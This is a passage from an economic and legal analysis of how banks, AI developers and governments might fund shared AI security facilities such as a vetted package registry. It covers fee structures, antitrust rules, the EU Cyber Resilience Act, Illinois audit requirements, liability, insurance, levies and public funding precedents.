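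Charging every firm the same fee can shut out small deployers. Suppose the registry costs $1 million and would benefit each of 30 small firms by $20,000. Split equally among these firms and ten large ones, the fee would be $25,000. The small firms would stay out and forgo a total of $600,000 in benefits, leaving the large firms to pay $100,000 each. If small firms paid $10,000 each and large firms $70,000, the fees would still cover the registry, and all 40 firms would be better off.

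Real organisations do scale their fees, though not always enough. At the Agentic AI Foundation, a company with 50 employees that is new to the Linux Foundation pays $10,000 for the lowest paid tier, or $200 per employee. A bank with 50,000 employees pays $95,000 for the same tier, or less than $2 per employee. This difference matters little for MCP, which is free to use, but a similar fee scale would shut many small firms out of a members-only registry.

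Banks have long paid for shared security. American financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to exchange warnings about threats. It now has thousands of members worldwide, who pay fees based on their size. Members receive reports of attacks that other members have seen, along with analysis by the centre's staff. The centre has lasted more than 25 years, so member-only access can clearly sustain a facility that needs daily work.

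The fee determines who can read the reports but doesn't make anyone write them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that, without further incentives, each firm in an information-sharing group would rather use the others' information than reveal its own. A sharing centre can therefore have full membership and enough funding while most of its useful reports come from a few large banks. Organisers should track how many members contribute, and could offer lower fees to those that do.

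Some package registries are considering a gentler version of the same idea, which is to charge heavy users. In 2024, Sonatype reported that 1% of the internet addresses downloading from Maven Central used more than 80% of the bandwidth, so charging those users would leave nearly everyone else with free access. The charge could also be small. At $40 per million downloads, the lower estimate for a registry like crates.io, a company with 100 million downloads a year would pay $4,000.

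Heavy users could avoid some of this by keeping their own copies of packages instead of downloading them repeatedly. That would reduce the registry's bandwidth costs but not the cost of checking new packages, which depends on how many people publish. Registries that need money for reviewers may therefore do better with an annual fee than a charge per download.

A registry can also keep its basic information free and charge for speed or service. Everyone could see the list of malicious packages, while members might also get warnings by direct feed and help with infected systems. Delaying public warnings, as Chainguard's Athena coalition delays public release of its repairs, would make membership more valuable but leave small firms exposed in the meantime. If outsiders keep suffering attacks that members already knew about, the registry is excluding too many people.

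### What competition law allows

All four arrangements may require competitors to talk to one another, which raises legal concerns. US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price fixing, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to a shared registry or testing centre, because it gives firms something new without fixing what they sell or charge.

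Two statutes offer more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Its definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include testing and exchanging research. The limit on damages applies only if firms notify the two federal competition agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, exempting exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. These could include warnings about malicious packages. Congress let that Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so firms would need to check that it is in force before relying on it.

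Felstead notes that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, firms can describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a "business review", in which the department states how it would apply the law. A review takes effort, but is probably worthwhile for a registry that will cost millions of dollars.

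Agreements to do less carry much more legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint relies largely on an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September and on the other companies' leaders publicly agreeing with it the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object only to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

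This case has little direct bearing on a registry, because a registry would not reduce what any firm offers its customers. But the plaintiffs sued six days after some public statements, without pointing to a signed contract, and that may well deter companies from harmless cooperation too.

The companies' chances of getting an exemption look poor. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Another senior US official was more open,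 saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Deployers probably don't need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities deserve special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, and several recommended business reviews. The Chamber, a business group, chose the panel and didn't publish a count of the answers. Still, if most of the experts think ordinary law can handle even a slowdown, it should be able to handle a registry. The lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

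One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. A registry run by large vendors could do similar harm by rejecting a competitor's tools. It needs published criteria, an appeals process and reviewers who don't work for the firms whose products they judge.

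Each arrangement carries its own legal risk. Firms that choose a lead supplier shouldn't promise not to build their own registries, because that would be an agreement to limit competition. An organiser who wants to find the cheapest supplier should collect cost estimates in confidence instead of circulating them among competitors. Members-only facilities can violate antitrust law by keeping rivals out. In 1945, the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press for letting its members block competing newspapers from joining. Banks that want developers to publish audits can each make an audit a condition of their own contracts, but a joint refusal to buy from developers without one could look like a boycott.

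### Which arrangement suits which good

A single facility may need more than one arrangement. Dues could pay a registry's reviewers, for example, even if one firm supplied the software.

| Type of good | Example | Arrangement to try first | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot, and at least one firm gains more than the whole cost | Sandbox software, or a test of a model that anyone can use | Named lead supplier, with a successor | Security reports go unanswered |
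| Threshold, and no firm gains enough to pay alone | A new testing centre | Conditional pledges, with a threshold just below full participation | Signatures stall and the organiser extends the deadline |
| Sum | Reviewing suspicious packages and skills | Shared dues, with a reserve | Members lapse and malware stays up longer |
| Club good | Private threat reports, or audit reports for subscribers | Fees that rise with the size of the firm | Small firms stay out, or few members contribute reports |
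| Weakest-link | Stopping every firm's agents from installing unchecked packages | A conditional pledge by every firm to meet a minimum standard, with inspections | Firms sign but don't comply |

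## Using legal duties, insurance and public funds

A firm can refuse to join any voluntary arrangement. Governments and insurers can remove that choice, or change what a firm gains from a facility or pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

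The example of the ten firms that would each gain $2 million a year from a $1 million registry illustrates how much each kind of intervention might achieve. The figures assume that firms with a choice follow the mixed equilibrium.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Chance of no registry | Average joint loss, compared with one agreed supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46% | $9 million |
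| Liability that raises each firm's gain to $5 million | Benefit | 17% | $9 million |
| A public grant for half of any supplier's cost | Cost | 21% | $4.7 million |
| A duty on each firm to run its own registry | Freedom to abstain | 0% | $9 million |
| A levy of $100,000 on each firm | Freedom to abstain | 0% | None |

Liability, like anything else that raises the benefit, makes a registry more likely but doesn't reduce the average loss. The levy works best, but if firms volunteered as often as people did in the experiments, it would recover only $3.1 million, and administrative costs could use up much of that.

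### One registry or ten?

Suppose a law requires every firm to vet the packages its agents install. A firm that waits can use another firm's registry if one opens, or else build its own for $1 million, the same amount volunteering would have cost. Waiting is therefore never worse than volunteering, so all ten firms may wait and then each build a registry.

Sharing one registry would save each firm $900,000, so the duty also gives them a reason to cooperate. But some firms might use the shared registry without paying. A law could prevent this by accepting a shared registry as proof of compliance only from firms that have a contract with its operator. Even if anyone could read the list of safe packages, the operator could refuse to certify a firm that hadn't paid, which would make compliance a club good. So whether the firms share one registry or build ten depends largely on what the law accepts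 as proof.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, raises this question for open-source software. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains. A company that sells an agent can be a manufacturer under the Act, but a bank that only runs one internally is not.

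The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the components they build into their products, including free ones. If they find a flaw, they must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix they have written, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*. One company's fix can then protect every other user. The Act doesn't specify which company should write the fix, so each may still hope that another will. But waiting has become riskier, because fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

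The Act puts lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support projects for commercial use. A steward must document a cybersecurity policy (Better Regulation, *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, 2024), and authorities can order it to correct failures (OpenSSF, *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*). The Act exempts stewards from fines but gives them no funding, so a registry operator with a handful of staff could have more paperwork without gaining any reviewers.

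*Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (Better Regulation, 2024) offers a possible source of money by letting the European Commission create voluntary programmes for assessing open-source components. If 500 manufacturers would each spend 10 hours checking the same library, a single 100-hour assessment could replace most of those 5,000 hours. In *ORC's Joint Statement*, Giacomoni (2026) describes a proposal for manufacturers to support the projects they rely on through such assessments, which would also spare maintainers from repeatedly answering the same compliance questions.

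In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Neag objects that charging for attestations would be a tax on open source. He argues that well-funded projects would look reliable and poor ones suspect, whatever the quality of their code. He adds that a signed statement goes out of date quickly, and that earlier American attestation forms didn't measurably improve security. He would leave responsibility with manufacturers and have projects publish automatically generated security data.

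Neag is probably right about signed forms. But his alternative does more to keep information current than to fund the tools that generate the data. If the data are free, each manufacturer can leave the cost of maintaining those tools to the others. The Act's record is too short to settle the matter, since even the reporting duties are only three months old.

### Illinois's yearly audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its duty on AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's safety requirements, including those for its own published safety framework. This duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty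 of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. California and New York don't require these audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Each developer will pay for its own audit, but there is little duplication because their models and practices differ. Deployers get something much closer to a shared facility, because a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If 40 banks use the same model, all of them can read the report, and none has to risk a worse contract by being the one that asks for it.

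However, the audit may not cover what the banks most want to know, because the law is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could pass the audit even if prompt injection could easily divert its model from its task, so banks would still need other tests for that weakness.

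The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a possible remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Some factories had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois could fund a similar pool with fees from developers. Each audit would still cover one company, but developers would share the auditing service.

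### Liability

A bank that has to compensate customers for harm done by its agent gains more from preventing that harm, so it may want a registry that it would otherwise consider too expensive. Suppose the registry costs $1 million and would prevent $800,000 in losses to the bank and $700,000 in losses to its customers. The bank would pay for the registry by itself only if it were liable for the customers' losses.

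Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses two weaknesses of liability. First, a company may be "judgment-proof", meaning it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause, so the worst outcomes have little influence on its decisions. Second, courts deciding negligence are supposed to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, but in practice they tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If no bank used a vetted registry, a court might not find any one bank negligent for lacking one, and the first bank to open a registry could raise the standard for every bank, including itself. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it has been, avoids this second weakness but not the first.

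Catalini and colleagues recommend combining liability with public investment in ways to check AI systems. This combination makes sense because liability gives firms a reason to want a registry but doesn't determine which of them should pay for it.

### Insurance

An insurer that covers many firms has a reason to consider their combined losses. Suppose the $2 million that each of the ten firms would gain from the registry is entirely avoided losses, and insurance covers 80% of them. A single insurer for all ten would save $16 million in claims by spending $1 million on the registry, which would put it in the position of Olson's large member.

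With the same insurance, each firm would save only $400,000 by having the registry, so none would pay for it alone. Economists call this reduction in care "moral hazard". If ten insurers covered one firm each, every insurer would gain $1.6 million from a registry but would prefer that another insurer paid for it. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that nobody supplied the registry would be 59%, compared with 46% without insurance.

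Trout draws a similar conclusion from other industries. Insurers can reduce harm by setting conditions, monitoring clients, charging careful clients less and funding safety research. But an insurer that makes its clients safer may lose them to a rival offering lower premiums, so insurers with a monopoly tend to invest more in prevention. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't meet this requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Ideally, they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and use it to jointly fund safety research that each might otherwise leave to the others.

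It is unclear whether anyone could price this insurance, because there are almost no past losses to learn from. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, while ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects no conventional insurer to offer cover much above $500 million. A mutual might offer that much, but its members would be insuring one another against events that could hit several of them at once. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research.

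Trout's argument is less useful to deployers than to developers. Trout gives a broad mandate that includes deployers and routine accidents as an example of bad design. Under it, competing insurers would wait for data on losses, exclude catastrophes where they could, and divide their attention among many clients, while the largest companies would insure themselves. Insurers already sell cover for ordinary AI failures without a mandate. Insurers are unlikely to fund a registry for deployers unless one insurer covers a large part of an industry or a group of banks forms its own mutual insurer.

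### What the nuclear operators did

American nuclear operators are the best precedent for companies that police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, researches safety, collects good practices and grades each operator. Operators also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to Trout, it requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the inspections in setting premiums. An operator that leaves INPO would therefore lose its eligibility for this insurance.

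Safety improved after INPO's founding, with emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the early 1990s. Trout considers the industry an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. It also didn't prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid, damage that years of inspections had missed.

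Insurance alone had not been enough either. The operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of conventional insurers, at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers may be better at solving collective problems, though a single accident is weak evidence.

AI companies differ from the nuclear operators of 1979 in ways that make an AI version of INPO harder to run. Most of those operators were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and so do many deployers. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences, and it once forced out a company's top executives by passing damaging information to that regulator. An AI company needs no such licence to operate in the United States. Peer pressure also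 worked among nuclear operators because there were few of them, whereas thousands of companies deploy AI agents.

A shared reputation could still unite a smaller group, such as the leading developers or the largest banks. Such a group would work better if a regulator could punish members who ignored its inspectors.

### A levy on the ten firms

A levy makes dues compulsory, so each of the ten firms pays its $100,000 and none can save money by leaving. This works well when all the firms benefit equally.

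Suppose instead that seven firms gain $2 million each and three gain only $50,000 each. The registry is still worthwhile, with a joint gain of $13.15 million after costs, but an equal levy would leave each of the three small beneficiaries $50,000 worse off. Exempting them would cost the other seven only about $43,000 more each and leave the joint gain unchanged. However, every firm would then have a reason to claim that it hardly benefits.

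Basing the levy on something the collector can measure would reduce this problem. If each of the three firms installed one-fortieth as many packages as a large beneficiary, and every firm paid per package, the three would owe about $3,500 each and the others about $141,000 each. All ten would gain more than they paid. But a firm that installs thousands of packages in a tightly sealed sandbox may get little from the registry and still receive a large bill.

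A compulsory levy can also fund a facility that isn't worth its cost. Suppose six firms would gain $120,000 each from the registry and the other four nothing. The total benefit would be $720,000, which is $280,000 less than the cost, but the six would each gain $20,000 after the levy and could outvote the rest. Voluntary contributions couldn't lead to this result, because the six wouldn't give enough to cover the cost. A majority could also reject a worthwhile registry. If four firms gained $2 million each and six gained $50,000 each, the six would vote against a registry worth more than eight times its cost. Whoever sets a levy therefore needs to estimate the total benefit, not just count supporters. An expiry date would force them to review that estimate.

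Laws in Illinois and New York already provide for small levies on AI developers. Illinois will charge each large developer its share of the cost of administering SB 315, plus any deficit from earlier years. New York will charge developers for the cost of handling their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. These fees fund a regulator's office, but a state could use the same billing system to fund sandboxes and registries. The Illinois deficit rule would be especially useful for a registry, because if one firm left the market, the others would automatically cover any resulting shortfall.

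American oil companies pay a larger levy, a fixed tax on each barrel, into a fund for oil spills. Trout objects that such a fund compensates victims without giving anyone a reason to be careful, so it also needs strict regulation. This objection matters less for a registry, which prevents harm instead of paying for it afterwards.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would give AI developers something they want, help with sharing data and computing power, and charge them a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress. A developer that cheated would lose access to future deals. The proposal is purely theoretical, and it depends on someone being able to calculate that extra risk.

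### How competition changes the effect of a levy

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about taxing developers. In the paper's model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe. As more companies join, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the race becomes more dangerous.

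When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources always speed up the race, but they make catastrophe less likely below this number of companies and more likely above it. Because a levy takes resources away, it could reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it among a handful of developers, unless the money paid for safety work that they would otherwise have cut.

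Under the model, developers might also have a sincere reason to ask for regulation. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says common rules can relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. If one company could credibly commit to moving more cautiously, the others would slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

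These results apply to developers racing for a large prize. A bank doesn't win anything comparable by skipping a registry, so the model has little bearing on deployers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a related model to separate the causes of racing into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. A levy or liability rule that makes companies pay for the harm would address only the second cause, and companies would still want to come first.

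### Facilities that governments pay for

A government can also pay for the registry, which leaves firms with no cost beyond their taxes. Germany has funded open-source software this way since 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024 the agency had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, or roughly €10 million a year. That is more than twice what Alpha-Omega granted over the same period. The best evidence of results is still the small study by one of the agency's employees, which didn't measure security.

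German taxpayers pay for this software, but users everywhere benefit from it, so governments can face a volunteer's dilemma too. An EU-wide fund would spread the cost, and the Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* describes a pilot now under way. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026), OpenForum Europe asks for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year.

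Supporters of public spending on open source often cite a 2021 study that put the return on each public euro at four to five euros, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*. OpenForum Europe co-wrote the study. The figure is for the whole economy, so it doesn't show what another euro for security would achieve.

CVE nearly lost its funding in April 2025, which showed the danger of relying on a single government. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifying number, so that companies, researchers and security tools can all refer to it the same way. The non-profit MITRE runs it with money from the US government. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months.

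Companies all over the world relied on CVE, and many could have afforded to keep it going, but none had a replacement ready. The US government had paid for so long that they had little reason to prepare one. Volunteers came forward quickly after the scare. Members of CVE's board announced a foundation to make it independent of any one government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database within weeks. Several catalogues are safer than one if they share the same numbers, but otherwise they could bring back the confusion that CVE was created to end. A reserve covering one year's costs would have been a simpler protection.

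In July 2026 the US government took on a larger role with Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of software flaws and get them fixed faster. Poireault reports that it will become a clearinghouse for open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure, and that CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private partners will take part. A single clearinghouse could spare maintainers more duplicate reports than another uncoordinated coalition could. But the White House said it would use the government's existing resources, so the programme may not bring any new money for the people who write and review the fixes. Some researchers may also hesitate to report flaws to a system that involves the military, since governments sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use.

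Among public bodies, government testing institutes come closest to supplying what AI deployers need. The UK's AI Security Institute provides free sandbox software, but public supply has limits. The institute cut its support for the companion library of tests when its budget was tight. A public body can have good reasons for such a cut, but to the people who depend on the facility, it looks much the same as a company withdrawing.

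### Whether public money drives out private money

If a government pays for a registry, firms that would have paid for it may keep their money. In the simplest economic theory of a good that depends on the sum of contributions, donors care only about the total, so a tax-funded contribution can displace private giving dollar for dollar.

In the volunteer's dilemma, even the possibility of public supply can do this. Suppose the ten firms must decide when there is a 20% chance that the government will open the registry. A firm is indifferent between paying and waiting when there is a 50% chance that neither the government nor any rival will supply it. Each firm therefore volunteers 5.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% when there is no chance of public supply, and the chance of having no registry rises slightly, from 46% to 47%. The government would have to be at least 54% likely to act before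 its involvement made a registry more likely. A vague official promise could therefore make a registry less likely, although a definite promise solves the problem.

Evidence from other fields suggests that displacement is large but incomplete. In an experiment published by the economist James Andreoni in 1993, compulsory contributions reduced voluntary ones by about 71% of the compulsory amount. Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the value of the grants. This was almost entirely because the charities that received grants put less effort into fundraising, not because donors lost interest. A government could counter that by requiring a registry to keep up its fundraising, or by matching private contributions.

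There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of open-source security. Private and public funding both grew after 2022, which would be surprising if one mostly replaced the other, but growing alarm about attacks could have increased both. Some companies would welcome public help. For example, GitHub, which pays for the npm registry, helped fund the feasibility study for the EU fund, according to OpenForum Europe.

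Displacement also does less harm when one supplier is enough. If the government opens a registry and a bank then cancels its plan for a second one, the bank saves $1 million and nobody loses protection. The loss is greater for reviewing packages, because contributions add up and each reviewer who leaves reduces the total. Public money would therefore do the most good by paying for a whole facility, with several years' funding announced at the start, or by matching what firms contribute to work that needs many people.
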